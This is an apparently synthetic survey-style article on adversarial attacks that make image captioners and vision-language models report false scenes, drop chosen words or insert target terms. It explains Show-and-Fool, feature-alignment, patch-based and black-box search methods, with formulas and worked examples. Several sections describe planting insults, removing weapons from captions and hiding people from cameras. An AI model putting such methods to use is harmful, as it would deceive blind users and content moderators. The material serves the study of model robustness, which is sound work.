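# Adversarial attacks that make vision-language models describe false scenes or write altered story endings

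## How models describe images, and what it means to attack a description

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with some text, and produces text. A model that writes a short description of the image is called a captioner, but VLMs also answer questions about a picture or write the last sentence of a story that the picture illustrates. People use these models to describe web pages to blind users, moderate content and interpret medical images. An adversarial image is one altered on purpose to make a model misread it. Researchers first made such images for classifiers, the networks that assign a single label to a picture. From 2017 they also made them for captioners, which produce a whole false sentence instead of a wrong label. That sentence can be perfectly grammatical, and a reader who does not see the image is unlikely to notice the error.

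### From pixels to a sentence

A typical VLM has three parts. A visual encoder turns pixels into numerical features, a projector converts those features into the format that the language part reads, and a language model writes the text. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole thing as one nested formula:

y = L(M(f(I)), T)

Here I is the image, T the text prompt, f the encoder, M the projector, L the language model and y the output.

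Qwen3-VL, the main model tested in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026), is a current example of how this works. Its encoder divides the image into a grid of small square patches and computes a vector for each. A merging step then combines every two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one visual token. The visual tokens enter the language model in a row next to the prompt's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their order is fixed, so a given visual token always comes from the same spot in the image. Qwen3-VL also adds three further sets of visual tokens to the language model's early layers. These four streams are all the language model receives of the image, so an attacker who can rewrite them can change the scene for the language model.

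The text then comes out one token at a time. The language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it and starts again. Every choice depends on the image and on the tokens already written, so the log probability of a caption S with N tokens is a sum:

log P(S | I) = Σₜ log P(Sₜ | I, S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁)

The captioning models of the 2010s followed the same rule with a different architecture. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) trained *Show and Tell* to maximise the likelihood of human descriptions. A convolutional neural network condensed the picture into one vector, and a recurrent network, which carries a running memory from word to word, wrote the caption. The recurrent network took in the image vector as if it were a word preceding the caption, as *Going Beneath the Surface* (2019) explains, and after that it had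 only its memory of the picture. Show and Tell's successor, Show, Attend and Tell, kept a separate vector for each region of the image and could shift its focus among them as it wrote, according to the survey *Image Captioning based on Deep Learning Methods* (2019).

For an attacker, the bigger change is in the output, which is much longer than it used to be. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports average caption lengths on COCO, a standard set of photographs with five human captions each. Show and Tell averaged 9.1 words. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, averaged 49.5 under its default prompt, and IDEFICS-3 averaged 123.6. VLMs also take follow-up questions, which the old captioners did not, and it is hard to make a false description hold up under them. When Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar optimised images to force a set answer to one prompt,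 the attack largely failed once they asked for a free description instead.

### The perturbation and its budget

Most attacks add a small change δ to the image and leave the prompt unchanged. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 4, about 1.6% of the full range. Other limits exist, such as an L₀ budget, which caps how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

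*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the usual formulas for untargeted and targeted attacks. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises a loss L between the model's output and the correct one, so any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises the loss between the output and a chosen target. The target can be a text, or an image whose content the model should report while people still see the source image. For a text target, the loss is usually the average of −log P over its tokens, with each token's probability computed as though the model had already written the target tokens before it (teacher forcing).

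The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising each pixel's value would raise or lower the loss. The attack keeps only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by a fixed step α in that direction. It then applies Π, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value.

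Suppose a pixel has an original value of 120, the budget is 4 and the step is 2. After a few rounds of an untargeted attack, the pixel is at 123 and its gradient is +0.03, so making it brighter makes the correct caption less likely. The sign is +1, so the step moves the pixel to 125. The budget allows only 116 to 124, so the projection sets it to 124. A gradient of 300 would have given the same result, because the step uses only the sign. In a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance to the chosen output and the attack lowers it, so the plus in the formula becomes a minus and the same gradient would move the pixel from 123 to 121. The attack updates all pixels at once and repeats the step until the loss stops improving. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full size ε.

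Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, but researchers commonly assume that it also applies to models that write sentences.

### What the attacker knows

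PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access, including the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. In the grey-box setting, the attacker knows part of the model, most often the visual encoder, because many companies and laboratories build their VLMs around the same few public encoders. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Some black-box attackers query the model repeatedly and keep the changes to the image that help. Others build the image without querying the model, using a surrogate, which is an open model whose gradients they can compute. They hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim model.

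Attacks on an encoder alone take little compute because they skip the language model. Untargeted attacks push the altered image's features away from those of the clean image, while targeted attacks, known as feature alignment, pull them towards those of a target image. Zhang, Bai and colleagues point out that such an image transfers only if the change also disturbs the victim model's encoder, which may divide the image differently and have been trained on different data. The disturbance must then carry through the projector and the language model to the final text.

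Jain and colleagues counted 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities of multimodal language models. Of these, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix several levels. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work on models with a language model at the core, so it leaves out older captioners. Only 20 of the 65 works target the correctness of the output; the rest aim to extract forbidden content, hijack instructions or poison the training data.

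### Two things called a semantic attack

Researchers use "semantic attack" for two quite different operations. In one, the picture looks unchanged to people, but the model describes a different scene. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar use the term this way. In one of their examples, changing each pixel in a photograph of a dog by at most 4/255 makes Qwen3-VL describe a cat.

In the other kind of attack, the attacker visibly edits or generates the picture. Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, list adding or removing objects, changing colour schemes and swapping backgrounds as possible edits. They make these edits with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, and they tested the results on classifiers. Such an edit has no ε limit and only has to look natural.

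An invisible perturbation does not change what people see in an image, so the clean image's caption is still correct. A visible edit can make that caption wrong. If an attacker paints in a second dog, for example, a model that reports two dogs is right. A study of visible edits therefore has to show that people still interpret the edited image as they did the original. Because the two kinds of attack differ in what counts as an error, their success rates should not be ranked together.

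### Why a sentence is harder to attack than a label

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) present Show-and-Fool, by their account the first attack on neural captioners. They call the task "strictly harder" than attacking a classifier. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, whereas a captioner with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can in principle produce 10⁴⁰ different ten-word strings. Treating each caption as a separate class gives far too many classes and puts sentences that mean the same thing in different ones.

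The words also depend on one another, which the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives as the reason a captioner is harder to fool than a visual model alone. To force an exact sentence, the attacker has to get the model to choose the target word at every position. If each of ten target words has a probability of 90% given the words before it, a model that samples its words produces the full sentence only 35% of the time. But the same dependence also helps the attacker, because a false caption has to read well to deceive anyone, and the victim model supplies much of the fluency itself. For example, a language model that has just written "a brown teddy" can continue with "bear" with little help from the image.

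"Strictly harder" fits targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks have nearly the opposite problem, because success is too easy to claim. Zhang, Bai and colleagues count a transfer as successful when the output differs from the correct y. A different label is plainly an error, but a caption can change from "a dog on a sofa" to "a dog lying on a couch" and still be correct. The measured success of an untargeted attack on captions therefore depends on how the study distinguishes false captions from merely different ones.

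### Measuring whether a description is false

The oldest measure in use is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and scores how many word sequences a text shares with a human reference. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *AICAttack*, give the common version:

BLEU-4 = BP × exp( ¼ Σₙ log pₙ ), for n = 1 to 4

Here pₙ is the share of the caption's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty for captions that are too short. The attack searches for pixel changes that lower BLEU, and a lower score counts as success.

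In an invented example, the reference caption is "a man is carrying a small child across the street". One model writes "a man is carrying a small rifle across the street". This matches nine of ten words, seven of nine word pairs, five of eight triples and three of seven four-word sequences, giving a BLEU-4 score of about 0.66. Another model writes "someone walks over the road with a toddler in his arms". Only "the" and "a" match, with no matching pairs, so BLEU-4 is zero. Judging attacks by the fall in BLEU therefore rates the harmless paraphrase as more successful than the false report of a rifle. Using several references per image, as COCO does, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

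Sarto and colleagues report that BLEU-4 ranks a true caption above a copy with one wrong word 66.2% of the time on the FOIL test set, where guessing would give about 50%. CIDEr, a measure designed for captions, reaches 85.7%. It gives more weight to word sequences that are rare across the dataset, so "rifle" counts for more than "the". But it also penalizes captions that depart from the dataset's usual style. On COCO, it gives LLaVA-1.5's long descriptions 0.3 and the same model's short ones 69.6, and it scores human captions (87.6) below those of Show and Tell (97.2). An attack that only made a model wordier would therefore appear to do severe damage. Neither measure uses the image, and *CapProbe* (2026) adds that measures of this family cannot evaluate negation or check whether relations are accurate.

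CLIP similarity uses the image as well as the text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that matching pairs land close together, and *BEiTScore* (2026) describes CLIPScore as a scaled cosine similarity between the two embeddings. With a small CLIP model, CLIPScore gets 87.2% on FOIL, barely above CIDEr. It measures how well a caption fits the picture overall and tends to miss a wrong detail or a small object. Many attackers also use CLIP as their surrogate. In that case, a score computed on the altered image comes from the encoder that the attacker set out to fool, so the comparison should use the clean image or the target's description.

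Keyword matching counts the content words that two descriptions share. It misses synonyms and ignores negation, so "there is no dog" still counts as a match for "dog". Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar note that in targeted attacks, an output that adds the target content can score high on both keyword matching and similarity even if it keeps the source content. This happens often because VLMs tend to merge the two into one coherent scene, which Zhang et al. call semantic fusion.

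Many recent studies use a language model as the judge. How well this works depends on what information the judge is given. CLAIR, which compares a caption with the references only, scores 81.4% on FOIL, lower than CIDEr; FLEUR, which also uses the image, scores 96.8%. *CapProbe* reports that language-model judges favour longer or more fluent text, which is a problem here because the attacker wants text that is fluent and false. Narrow questions reduce the effect of this bias compared with an overall grade.

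Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar asked the attacked model separate questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, mark each answer. To pass their strict test, the attacked model must name the target as the main object, confirm that the target is present and deny that the source is present. The result depends heavily on the test used. At ε = 2/255, the attacked Qwen3-VL confirmed the target's presence for 35.0% of image pairs but passed the strict test for 8.7%. A study could report either figure in its abstract as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion.

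## Forcing a chosen sentence or word, from 2017

Show-and-Fool, the 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues, starts from a photograph and an unrelated sentence. It uses white-box access to the captioning model Show and Tell to search for the smallest change to the photograph that makes the model output that sentence word for word. Most later attacks on captioners keep this basic method but change the requirements for the sentence or the part of the image that the attacker may alter.

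### How Show-and-Fool works

The attack has no fixed pixel budget. It minimises a sum of two terms instead:

c · loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖₂²

The first term measures how far the captioner is from writing the target. The second, the squared L₂ distortion, is the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are scaled from −1 to 1. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. A larger c makes the attack more likely to succeed but allows more noise. Chen and colleagues try five values of c for each image. They start at 1, multiply by ten until the attack works, and then try values between one that failed and one that worked. Each try takes 1,000 steps of gradient descent, or about 38 seconds on a single graphics card.

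The obvious loss is the negative log probability of the target caption. For their main experiments they use another one, which works on the captioner's raw word scores (logits) instead of the probabilities. At each position t, it compares the target word Sₜ with its strongest rival:

loss = Σₜ max{ −m, maxₖ≠Sₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ) }

Here zₜ(k) is the score of word k at position t, and m is a safety margin, usually 1. The attack computes the scores with teacher forcing.

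In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a stop sign yields "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". Suppose that, after "A brown", the captioner scores "dog" at 7.2, "teddy" at 5.0 and every other word lower (these scores are invented). This makes "dog" about nine times as likely as "teddy". The term for this position is 7.2 − 5.0 = 2.2, and its gradient pushes "teddy" up and "dog" down. Some steps later "teddy" has 6.8 and "dog" 6.5, so the term is −0.3. The captioner would now pick "teddy", but a change made to promote another word could reverse this small lead, so the gradient keeps widening it. At 7.4 against 6.3, the difference is −1.1. The formula replaces this with −1, so the gradient for this position drops to zero and the optimiser works on words that are not yet safely ahead.

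The choice of loss made little difference. The log-probability version succeeded for 95.4% of images and the score version for 95.8%. Chen and colleagues recommend the score version because some defences push probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that gradients can vanish, but the captioner they attacked had no defence.

Their second attack asks only that certain keywords appear somewhere in the caption. For each keyword, it makes the same comparison at every position and keeps the lowest result:

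loss = Σⱼ minₜ max{ −m, maxₖ≠Kⱼ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Kⱼ) }

Suppose the score for "frisbee" trails the leading word's by 4.0 at the second position, 0.7 at the fifth and 2.5 at the eighth. The attack counts only the smallest gap, so it tries to make "frisbee" the fifth word. Since there is no target sentence to feed in, the attack feeds in the captioner's current caption and refreshes it every five steps. Keywords can also compete for the same position. If "dog" and "cat" are the two leading candidates for the second word, both look close to success, but only one can go there. Once a keyword leads at a position, a gate therefore excludes the other keywords from it. With "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" as keywords, and the captioner supplying the verb and the grammar, a photograph of a cake was captioned "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

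### What the 95.8% covers

Chen and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 random COCO images and counted a success only if the caption matched the target exactly. They chose the targets at random from captions that Show and Tell had written for other photographs, so the 95.8% success rate is for sentences the model was already known to produce. The average distortion was 2.21. If spread evenly over the encoder's 299 × 299 colour input, this would change each value by about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale, far too little to see.

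The keyword attack succeeded for 97.1% of images with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three. Forcing one keyword and leaving the grammar to the captioner required less distortion (1.59) than forcing a whole sentence, but forcing three keywords required more (2.63).

As a control, they attacked only the image classifier that Show and Tell uses as its encoder. Two standard attacks forced the chosen label on all 800 test images, but the label, or a word for a broader category such as "food" for broccoli, appeared in only 22.4% of the captions under one attack and 34.5% under the other. Changing the classifier's label was therefore not enough to control the caption. Later attacks on encoders target their features instead.

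To test transfer, Chen and colleagues took images that had worked on Show and Tell and gave them to Show, Attend and Tell. The two models had the same encoder architecture, with separately tuned weights, and the same training photographs. The second model only had to write something similar to the target, as measured by BLEU. In the mildest setting, with a distortion of 3.3, its captions scored a BLEU-4 of 0.109 against the target and 0.203 against its own captions for the clean images, so they were still closer to the clean captions. In the strongest setting, the scores were 0.245 and 0.066. This is a substantial shift towards the target, since the two models' captions for the same clean photograph score only 0.352 against each other. But the distortion had risen to 21.8, about ten times what the white-box attack needed, so their description "highly transferable" holds only if the attacker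 can add that much noise.

### Fixing some words and leaving others free

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, fix words at chosen positions and leave the rest open. A target might be "A bird is _ over a _ of water". The open words are latent variables, meaning unknowns that the method has to account for without being told their values. The probability of the partial caption is a sum over every way of filling the blanks:

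P(fixed | I + δ) = Σ P(fixed, free | I + δ)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two blanks already give 100 million fillings, so Xu and colleagues propose two ways around the full sum.

The first is generalized expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step estimates how likely each word is in each blank, without changing the noise. The maximization step keeps the three most likely words per blank, which gives nine possible fillings for two blanks. It then adjusts the noise to make the fixed words more probable across those fillings, weighting each filling by its probability. A penalty on ‖δ‖₂² keeps the noise small.

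The second is a latent structural support vector machine. It fills the blanks with the captioner's most probable words and searches for the highest-scoring rival caption, adding a bonus to a rival's score for every fixed word it gets wrong. It then adjusts the noise to raise the target's score relative to that rival's. The method compares whole captions, whereas Show-and-Fool, which also uses a margin, compares single words and assumes each time that the preceding words are already right.

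They tested both methods on three captioners: Show and Tell; Show, Attend and Tell; and SCST, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its captions. They attacked each captioner on 1,000 COCO images with five targets per image, again drawn from that captioner's own captions for other photographs. An attack counted as a success only if every fixed word appeared in its exact place.

| Captioner | Method | Whole caption | One free word | Three free words | One fixed word |
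|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Attend and Tell | Expectation maximization | 99.3% | 91.5% | 56.0% | 89.1% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | Support vector machine | 98.1% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 85.0% |
| SCST | Expectation maximization | 99.2% | 91.7% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| SCST | Support vector machine | 98.0% | 91.6% | 76.0% | 56.9% |
| Show and Tell | Expectation maximization | 44.0% | 50.3% | 34.1% | 46.1% |
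| Show and Tell | Support vector machine | 49.2% | 58.1% | 39.8% | 28.7% |

On Show, Attend and Tell and on SCST, targets with some words left free were harder to force than complete sentences, because each free word makes the words after it less predictable. In one failed attack in the supplement by Xu and colleagues, the target was "A _ of people playing _ game of soccer". The captioner put "soccer" in the second blank because "playing soccer" is a common phrase, and the ending "game of soccer" no longer fitted. Successful attacks can also produce nonsense. With the bird target above, the captioner described a photograph of a double-decker bus as "A bird is sitting over a truck of water". All the fixed words are in place, and "truck" probably comes from the bus still in the picture.

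Show and Tell was harder to attack because it receives the image only once, before the first word. The gradient for a late word must pass back through all the earlier ones, and the success rate fell with each later word position. The other two captioners use the image at every word. Current VLMs can also use their visual tokens at every step, so in this respect they resemble the captioners that were easier to attack.

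The 44.0% for Show and Tell seems hard to reconcile with the 95.8% in the original Show-and-Fool experiments. Xu and colleagues also reran Show-and-Fool on the model version from those experiments, where it succeeded for 65.9% of targets, compared with 71.3% for expectation maximization and 50.0% for the support vector machine. But they used the same trade-off between loss and noise for every image, whereas Chen and colleagues had searched for a good one for each image. That probably explains much of the gap. Success rates mean little without the amount of noise used, because the trade-off can change them greatly. On Show, Attend and Tell, a heavier penalty on noise cut the success rate of expectation maximization from 99.3% to 41.3%, and an even heavier penalty cut it to 1.2%.

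A strong perturbation can transfer the subject of a caption to a related model, but the exact wording hardly ever transfers. When Xu and colleagues gave images built for one captioner to another, the second wrote the exact target in 2.3% of cases for the best pair. From Show and Tell to Show, Attend and Tell, the rate was 0.03% with one method and zero with the other. These results are consistent with the earlier transfer test, which used far more noise and accepted similar sentences.

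Some sentences seem impossible to produce with any noise. Xu and colleagues tried a few targets in styles that are rare in the training captions. Of the three captioners, only Show, Attend and Tell could produce the passive "A frisbee is played by a young boy on the beach", and none could produce "a frisbee which is orange". This small test suggests that the attacker is choosing among sentences the captioner can already produce. Xu and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, which only lowers the probability of the correct caption. One result began "A girl green green green" and kept repeating the word. The captioner's fluency therefore helps the attacker only if the noise steers it towards another sensible sentence, since an attack without a target can produce gibberish that deceives nobody.

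### Removing a word, and confining the noise

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal*, make a captioner drop chosen words while it describes the rest of the picture correctly. Such a description can mislead without containing a false word. They train a network to generate the adversarial noise, using a loss with three parts. One penalises the unwanted words, another penalises errors in the remaining description, and the third filters the noise. On two captioners, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words, while accuracy on the remaining content stayed at 97.3% and 97.4%.

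An attack might change a photograph's caption from "a man holding a knife next to a cake" to "a man next to a cake". The second caption is true, reads naturally and still shares most of its words with any human reference, so neither a fluency check nor a modest drop in BLEU would reveal the attack. Someone has to compare the caption with the picture to notice that the knife is missing. For a blind user, or a moderator who searches captions for weapons, this omission could matter more than a completely wrong sentence about a teddy bear.

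Kwon and Kim (2022), in *Restricted‐Area Adversarial Example Attack for Image Captioning Model*, add minimal noise to only one area of a COCO photograph. The captioner misinterprets the result, while people still recognise the picture. Confining the noise to one area is also a step towards physical attacks, since an attacker can alter only part of a real scene, for example by putting a sticker on a jacket.

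Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built such a sticker in *CAPatch*. A Show-and-Fool perturbation is made for one photograph, but a camera films a moving person at changing distances and in changing light. The researchers therefore trained a single patch on many images, randomly varying the patch's position, size, rotation, brightness and contrast. The training also increased the captioner's attention to the patch, but only for words that carry content, such as "bird" or "water". When they increased attention too much, the captioner wrote "A bird is flying over a bird".

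Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested six target captions using a digital patch that covered about 6% of the image. Depending on the caption, the patch replaced the description in 81.5% to 98.4% of images on Show, Attend and Tell, and in 41.7% to 87.1% on Bottom-up Top-down, a captioner that first detects objects and then describes them. Show-and-Fool replaced none of the captions in their comparison, as expected of a method that tailors its noise to one image. When volunteers wore printed patches in front of cameras, the attack replaced the caption in 73.1% of cases. It was better at hiding the person, suppressing words such as "man" or "woman" in 92.4% of cases. The patch is plainly visible, so the deception would fail if someone checked the footage.

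### CaptionFool: one pattern for every image

Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, brings this line of work to a captioner built on transformers. The victim is BLIP, a 2022 model from Salesforce whose encoder cuts a 384 × 384 image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The attack adds the same pattern to the pixels of the same seven squares in every image. Parekh counts them as 7 of 577 patches, about 1.2% of the picture. (The grid has 576 squares; the encoder adds one summary token.)

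To find the pattern, Parekh runs a batch of Flickr photographs through BLIP, notes which squares receive the most attention in each one, and keeps those that come up most often. The attack then optimises one pattern for these squares across all the photographs, so that BLIP assigns a high probability to "a picture of a [term]". A small extra component of the loss targets the encoder's attention. The attack needs white-box access to BLIP but no access to its training data. The attacker can then add the pattern to new images without further optimisation.

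Parekh reports average success rates of 94% for inoffensive words, 96% for insults and 95% for offensive slang on 50 COCO photographs not used in the optimisation. With three squares instead of seven, success rates were roughly 50 to 60%. The rates listed for the individual insults average 93%, not 96%, but the difference is small. With 50 images, each photograph changes a word's rate by two points.

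The extent of the attacker's control is less clear. Parekh describes the outputs as "arbitrary target captions", but every target is a single term in the same short template. The example for "bottle" reads "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". If that counts as a success, the figures are comparable with Show-and-Fool's keyword results, not its exact-sentence results. Parekh also says that the inoffensive words do not occur in COCO's training captions, which would make them a test of unfamiliar vocabulary. That cannot be true of "cake", because Show and Tell, trained on COCO, wrote "A cake that is sitting on a table" about a clean photograph. The 94% for "eschew" is better evidence about unfamiliar words, because few captions would contain it.

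In *One Patch to Rule Them All*, a web post about the work, Parekh goes further, saying that a dog becomes "a man holding a gun" and that people see no difference in the images. The paper tests no target of that kind. It also builds on a method that does not limit how strongly the pixels in the chosen squares change, and it describes the result as a noisy patch that resembles damage from a faulty sensor. People may well miss such a patch in a busy photograph, but that does not make it invisible.

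BLIP is the only model in these experiments, and Parekh names BLIP-2 and GPT-4V as untested. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a severe drop in the quality of BLIP-2's captions under adversarial images at ε = 8/255, but making a caption worse is much easier than forcing the model to write a chosen one.

The loss functions would carry over to an open VLM, since it also scores one token at a time, and the output-space attacks that began in 2023 rely on this. The seven squares may not, because their pattern fits one grid at one image size and a model such as Qwen3-VL processes its patches differently. The attacks in these experiments also had to fool the captioners only once, for one short sentence. A current VLM may write a hundred words and then answer questions about them, and no experiment with CaptionFool tests whether the planted word would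 persist throughout.

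## Steering captions without the language model's gradients, from 2019

Show-and-Fool and most of its successors send gradients back through the whole captioner, so the attacker needs a copy of the language model and has to redo the attack when the developers replace that model. Other researchers designed attacks that use only the visual encoder or only the text that the captioner returns.

### Why control of the features is enough

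In the formula y = L(M(f(I)), T), the image I enters only through the encoder f. Suppose an attacker turns a source image into an image I′ whose features equal those of a target image Iₜ. Then

f(I′) = f(Iₜ) implies M(f(I′)) = M(f(Iₜ)),

and therefore L(M(f(I′)), T) = L(M(f(Iₜ)), T) for every prompt T.

The attacker doesn't need to know the projector M or the language model L, and the result also holds for follow-up questions. If the language model samples its words, the two images give the same probabilities but may not give the same words. The argument also requires f to represent everything the language part receives. On Qwen3-VL, f must include all four streams of visual tokens, because an attack that matches only one leaves information from the source image in the other three.

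In practice the features match only approximately. For a linear projector with weight matrix W, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, bound what happens next:

σ_min(W) · ‖Δf‖ ≤ ‖ΔM‖ ≤ σ_max(W) · ‖Δf‖

Here Δf is the difference between two images' features, and ΔM is the difference after the projector. The singular values σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest factors by which W can stretch a vector. A targeted attack relies on the upper bound, which keeps the language model's input close to the target's when the features are close. An untargeted attack relies on the lower bound, which stops the projector from cancelling the disturbance. Mei and colleagues measured a σ_min of about 0.597 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, well above zero. Their proof does not cover projectors with a nonlinear step.

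Neither bound covers the final text. Suppose that, for the target image, the language model scores "cat" at 6.1 and "dog" at 6.0 (invented numbers). A mismatch that lowers the first score by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1 puts "dog" ahead, and the rest of the sentence then follows from "dog". If "cat" leads by 3, the same mismatch leaves it ahead. Close features therefore guarantee the target's text only if the leading word's margin is larger than the shift in scores at every position. The usual distance measures also combine all the features into one number. If 250 of 256 patches match the target perfectly and the other six still show the source's dog, the average distance is small, but the caption may still mention the dog.

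### Imitating another image

*Mimic and Fool*, by Chaturvedi and Garain, was an early attack of this kind. In *Ask, Attend, Attack*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe it as generating images that imitate the features of an original image. The captioner should then write the same caption for both. It succeeded for 74.0% of images on Show and Tell and 81.0% on Show, Attend and Tell.

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, train a generator network to produce the noise. The generator receives a fixed random pattern and outputs a perturbation, which the attack scales and adds to a source image. The result and a target image both pass through the captioner's encoder, and the training reduces the squared distance between their features:

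loss = ‖φⱼ(I′) − φⱼ(Iₜ)‖₂²

φⱼ is the output of an internal layer, the one that feeds the language part. Aafaq and colleagues call the setup a generative adversarial network, in which a generator normally competes with a second network that learns to spot its fakes. Here the second network is simply a pre-trained image classifier without its last layer. Since the generator's input never changes, the trained generator apparently adds the same noise to every image of a source class. That is a harder task than optimising new noise for each photograph, as Show-and-Fool does.

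They tested the attack on COCO, taking all images of one class as sources and a random image of another class as the target. At the lowest noise setting, Show and Tell wrote exactly the target image's caption for 31.9% of the sources, and at the highest for 64.1%. For Show, Attend and Tell, the rates were 39.3% and 66.7%. (The paper's prose assigns the second pair to Show and Tell, but its tables do not.)

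Because exact matching is strict, they also counted captions whose METEOR score against the target caption passed a threshold. METEOR measures word overlap and counts synonyms as matches. With a threshold of 0.15, the success rates at the highest noise setting rose to 90.1% and 95.3%. In one of the paper's examples, the target was "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground". The caption "a black and white dog sitting in a kitchen" passed even the strictest of the three thresholds, 0.25, although it omits the bottle.

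In their white-box attacks, Xu and colleagues had found Show and Tell much harder to control than Show, Attend and Tell. The two captioners were almost equally hard to control with the attack by Aafaq and colleagues, which sends no gradients through the language part. The size of the language part also made little difference. The highest noise setting cut CIDEr from 77.0 to 10.1 on a plain captioner with a memory size of 512, and from 67.9 to 8.6 on one with a memory size of 2,048.

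Aafaq and colleagues also compare their 66.7% success rate with those of Show-and-Fool's control attacks on the classifier's label (22.4% and 34.5%), but the 66.7% is for the other captioner. Their result on Show and Tell is a fairer comparison. At a distortion of 2.95, close to the 2.87 in the first control, their attack forced the whole caption in 47.7% of cases, so internal features are clearly a better target than the label. Full access still helps a lot, though, since Show-and-Fool itself succeeded about twice as often with less distortion.

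Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *I See Dead People*, moved the idea to a captioner built from transformers. Their victim, ViT-GPT2, joins a vision transformer to the language model GPT-2, and they call it the most used image-to-text model on the sharing platform Hugging Face. They optimise each image separately and need no generator. The two objectives are

untargeted: minimise cos(f(I), f(I′)) + λ‖I′ − I‖₂

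targeted: minimise 1 − cos(f(Iₜ), f(I′)) + λ‖I′ − I‖₂

with λ = 0.1 and a cap of ε on the change to any pixel. The cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction, which is a little weaker than equality because their lengths may differ.

The experiment used 1,000 photographs from Flickr30k, a set of about 31,800 captioned images, and kept only those that ViT-GPT2 already described well. At ε = 0.05 (about 13/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1), the untargeted attack lowered the CLIP score between image and caption from 0.273 to 0.166, and the targeted attack lowered it from 0.261 to 0.161. More noise did not reliably lower the score further. After the untargeted attack, it was 0.155, 0.182 and 0.189 at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Even before any noise was added, scores ranged from 0.261 to 0.364 across the rows of results. With 1,000 images per row, chance cannot explain this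 variation, so small differences between budgets mean little.

These scores show that the captions no longer fit the source image, but not whether they fit the target. Lapid and Sipper write that the model often produced the exact target caption, but they give no rate. In one untargeted example, the altered image of the painting *American Gothic* produced the caption "A table with a bunch of stuffed animals on top of it", whereas Xu and colleagues' untargeted attack on the words had produced gibberish. Pushing the features away from the source can evidently produce features that the language part turns into a caption of an ordinary scene. The altered images also produced the same false captions on Hugging Face's hosted copy of ViT-GPT2.

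### When the attacker sees only the caption

Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker who can only submit images and read the captions, without access to the encoder or the word probabilities. Because the attacker has no gradients, they search by differential evolution, which maintains a population of altered images (40 in their case), combines them into new ones and keeps those that do better. The full method, called Ask, Attend, Attack (AAA), has three stages.

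In the Ask step, the attacker chooses a target caption that the captioner can be made to write. The attacker names a theme, such as photography, and a search looks for altered images whose captions contain related words. The nouns, verbs and adjectives from those captions go into a dictionary, which the attacker uses to compose a target such as "a cute girl using a phone to take pictures of the fantastic TV".

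The Attend step determines where the noise should go. A text encoder finds the ImageNet category closest to the target sentence. An ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, then produces a heat map of the regions that matter most for that category. The heat map limits how much each pixel may change at the start of the search. The attack uses ResNet-50 only in this step, and other classifiers gave similar maps.

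Attack runs the search itself. For each pixel of a candidate image xⱼ, it proposes

v = xⱼ + F · (x₁ − x₂) + F · (x_best − xⱼ)

where x₁ and x₂ are two random members of the population, x_best is the best so far and F sets the step size. If the pixel's value is 120 in the candidate, 130 in the best image, and 124 and 118 in the two random ones, then F = 0.5 gives 120 + 3 + 5 = 128. The new image takes over some of the proposed values at random. It replaces the old one if CLIP's text encoder places its caption at least as close to the target sentence.

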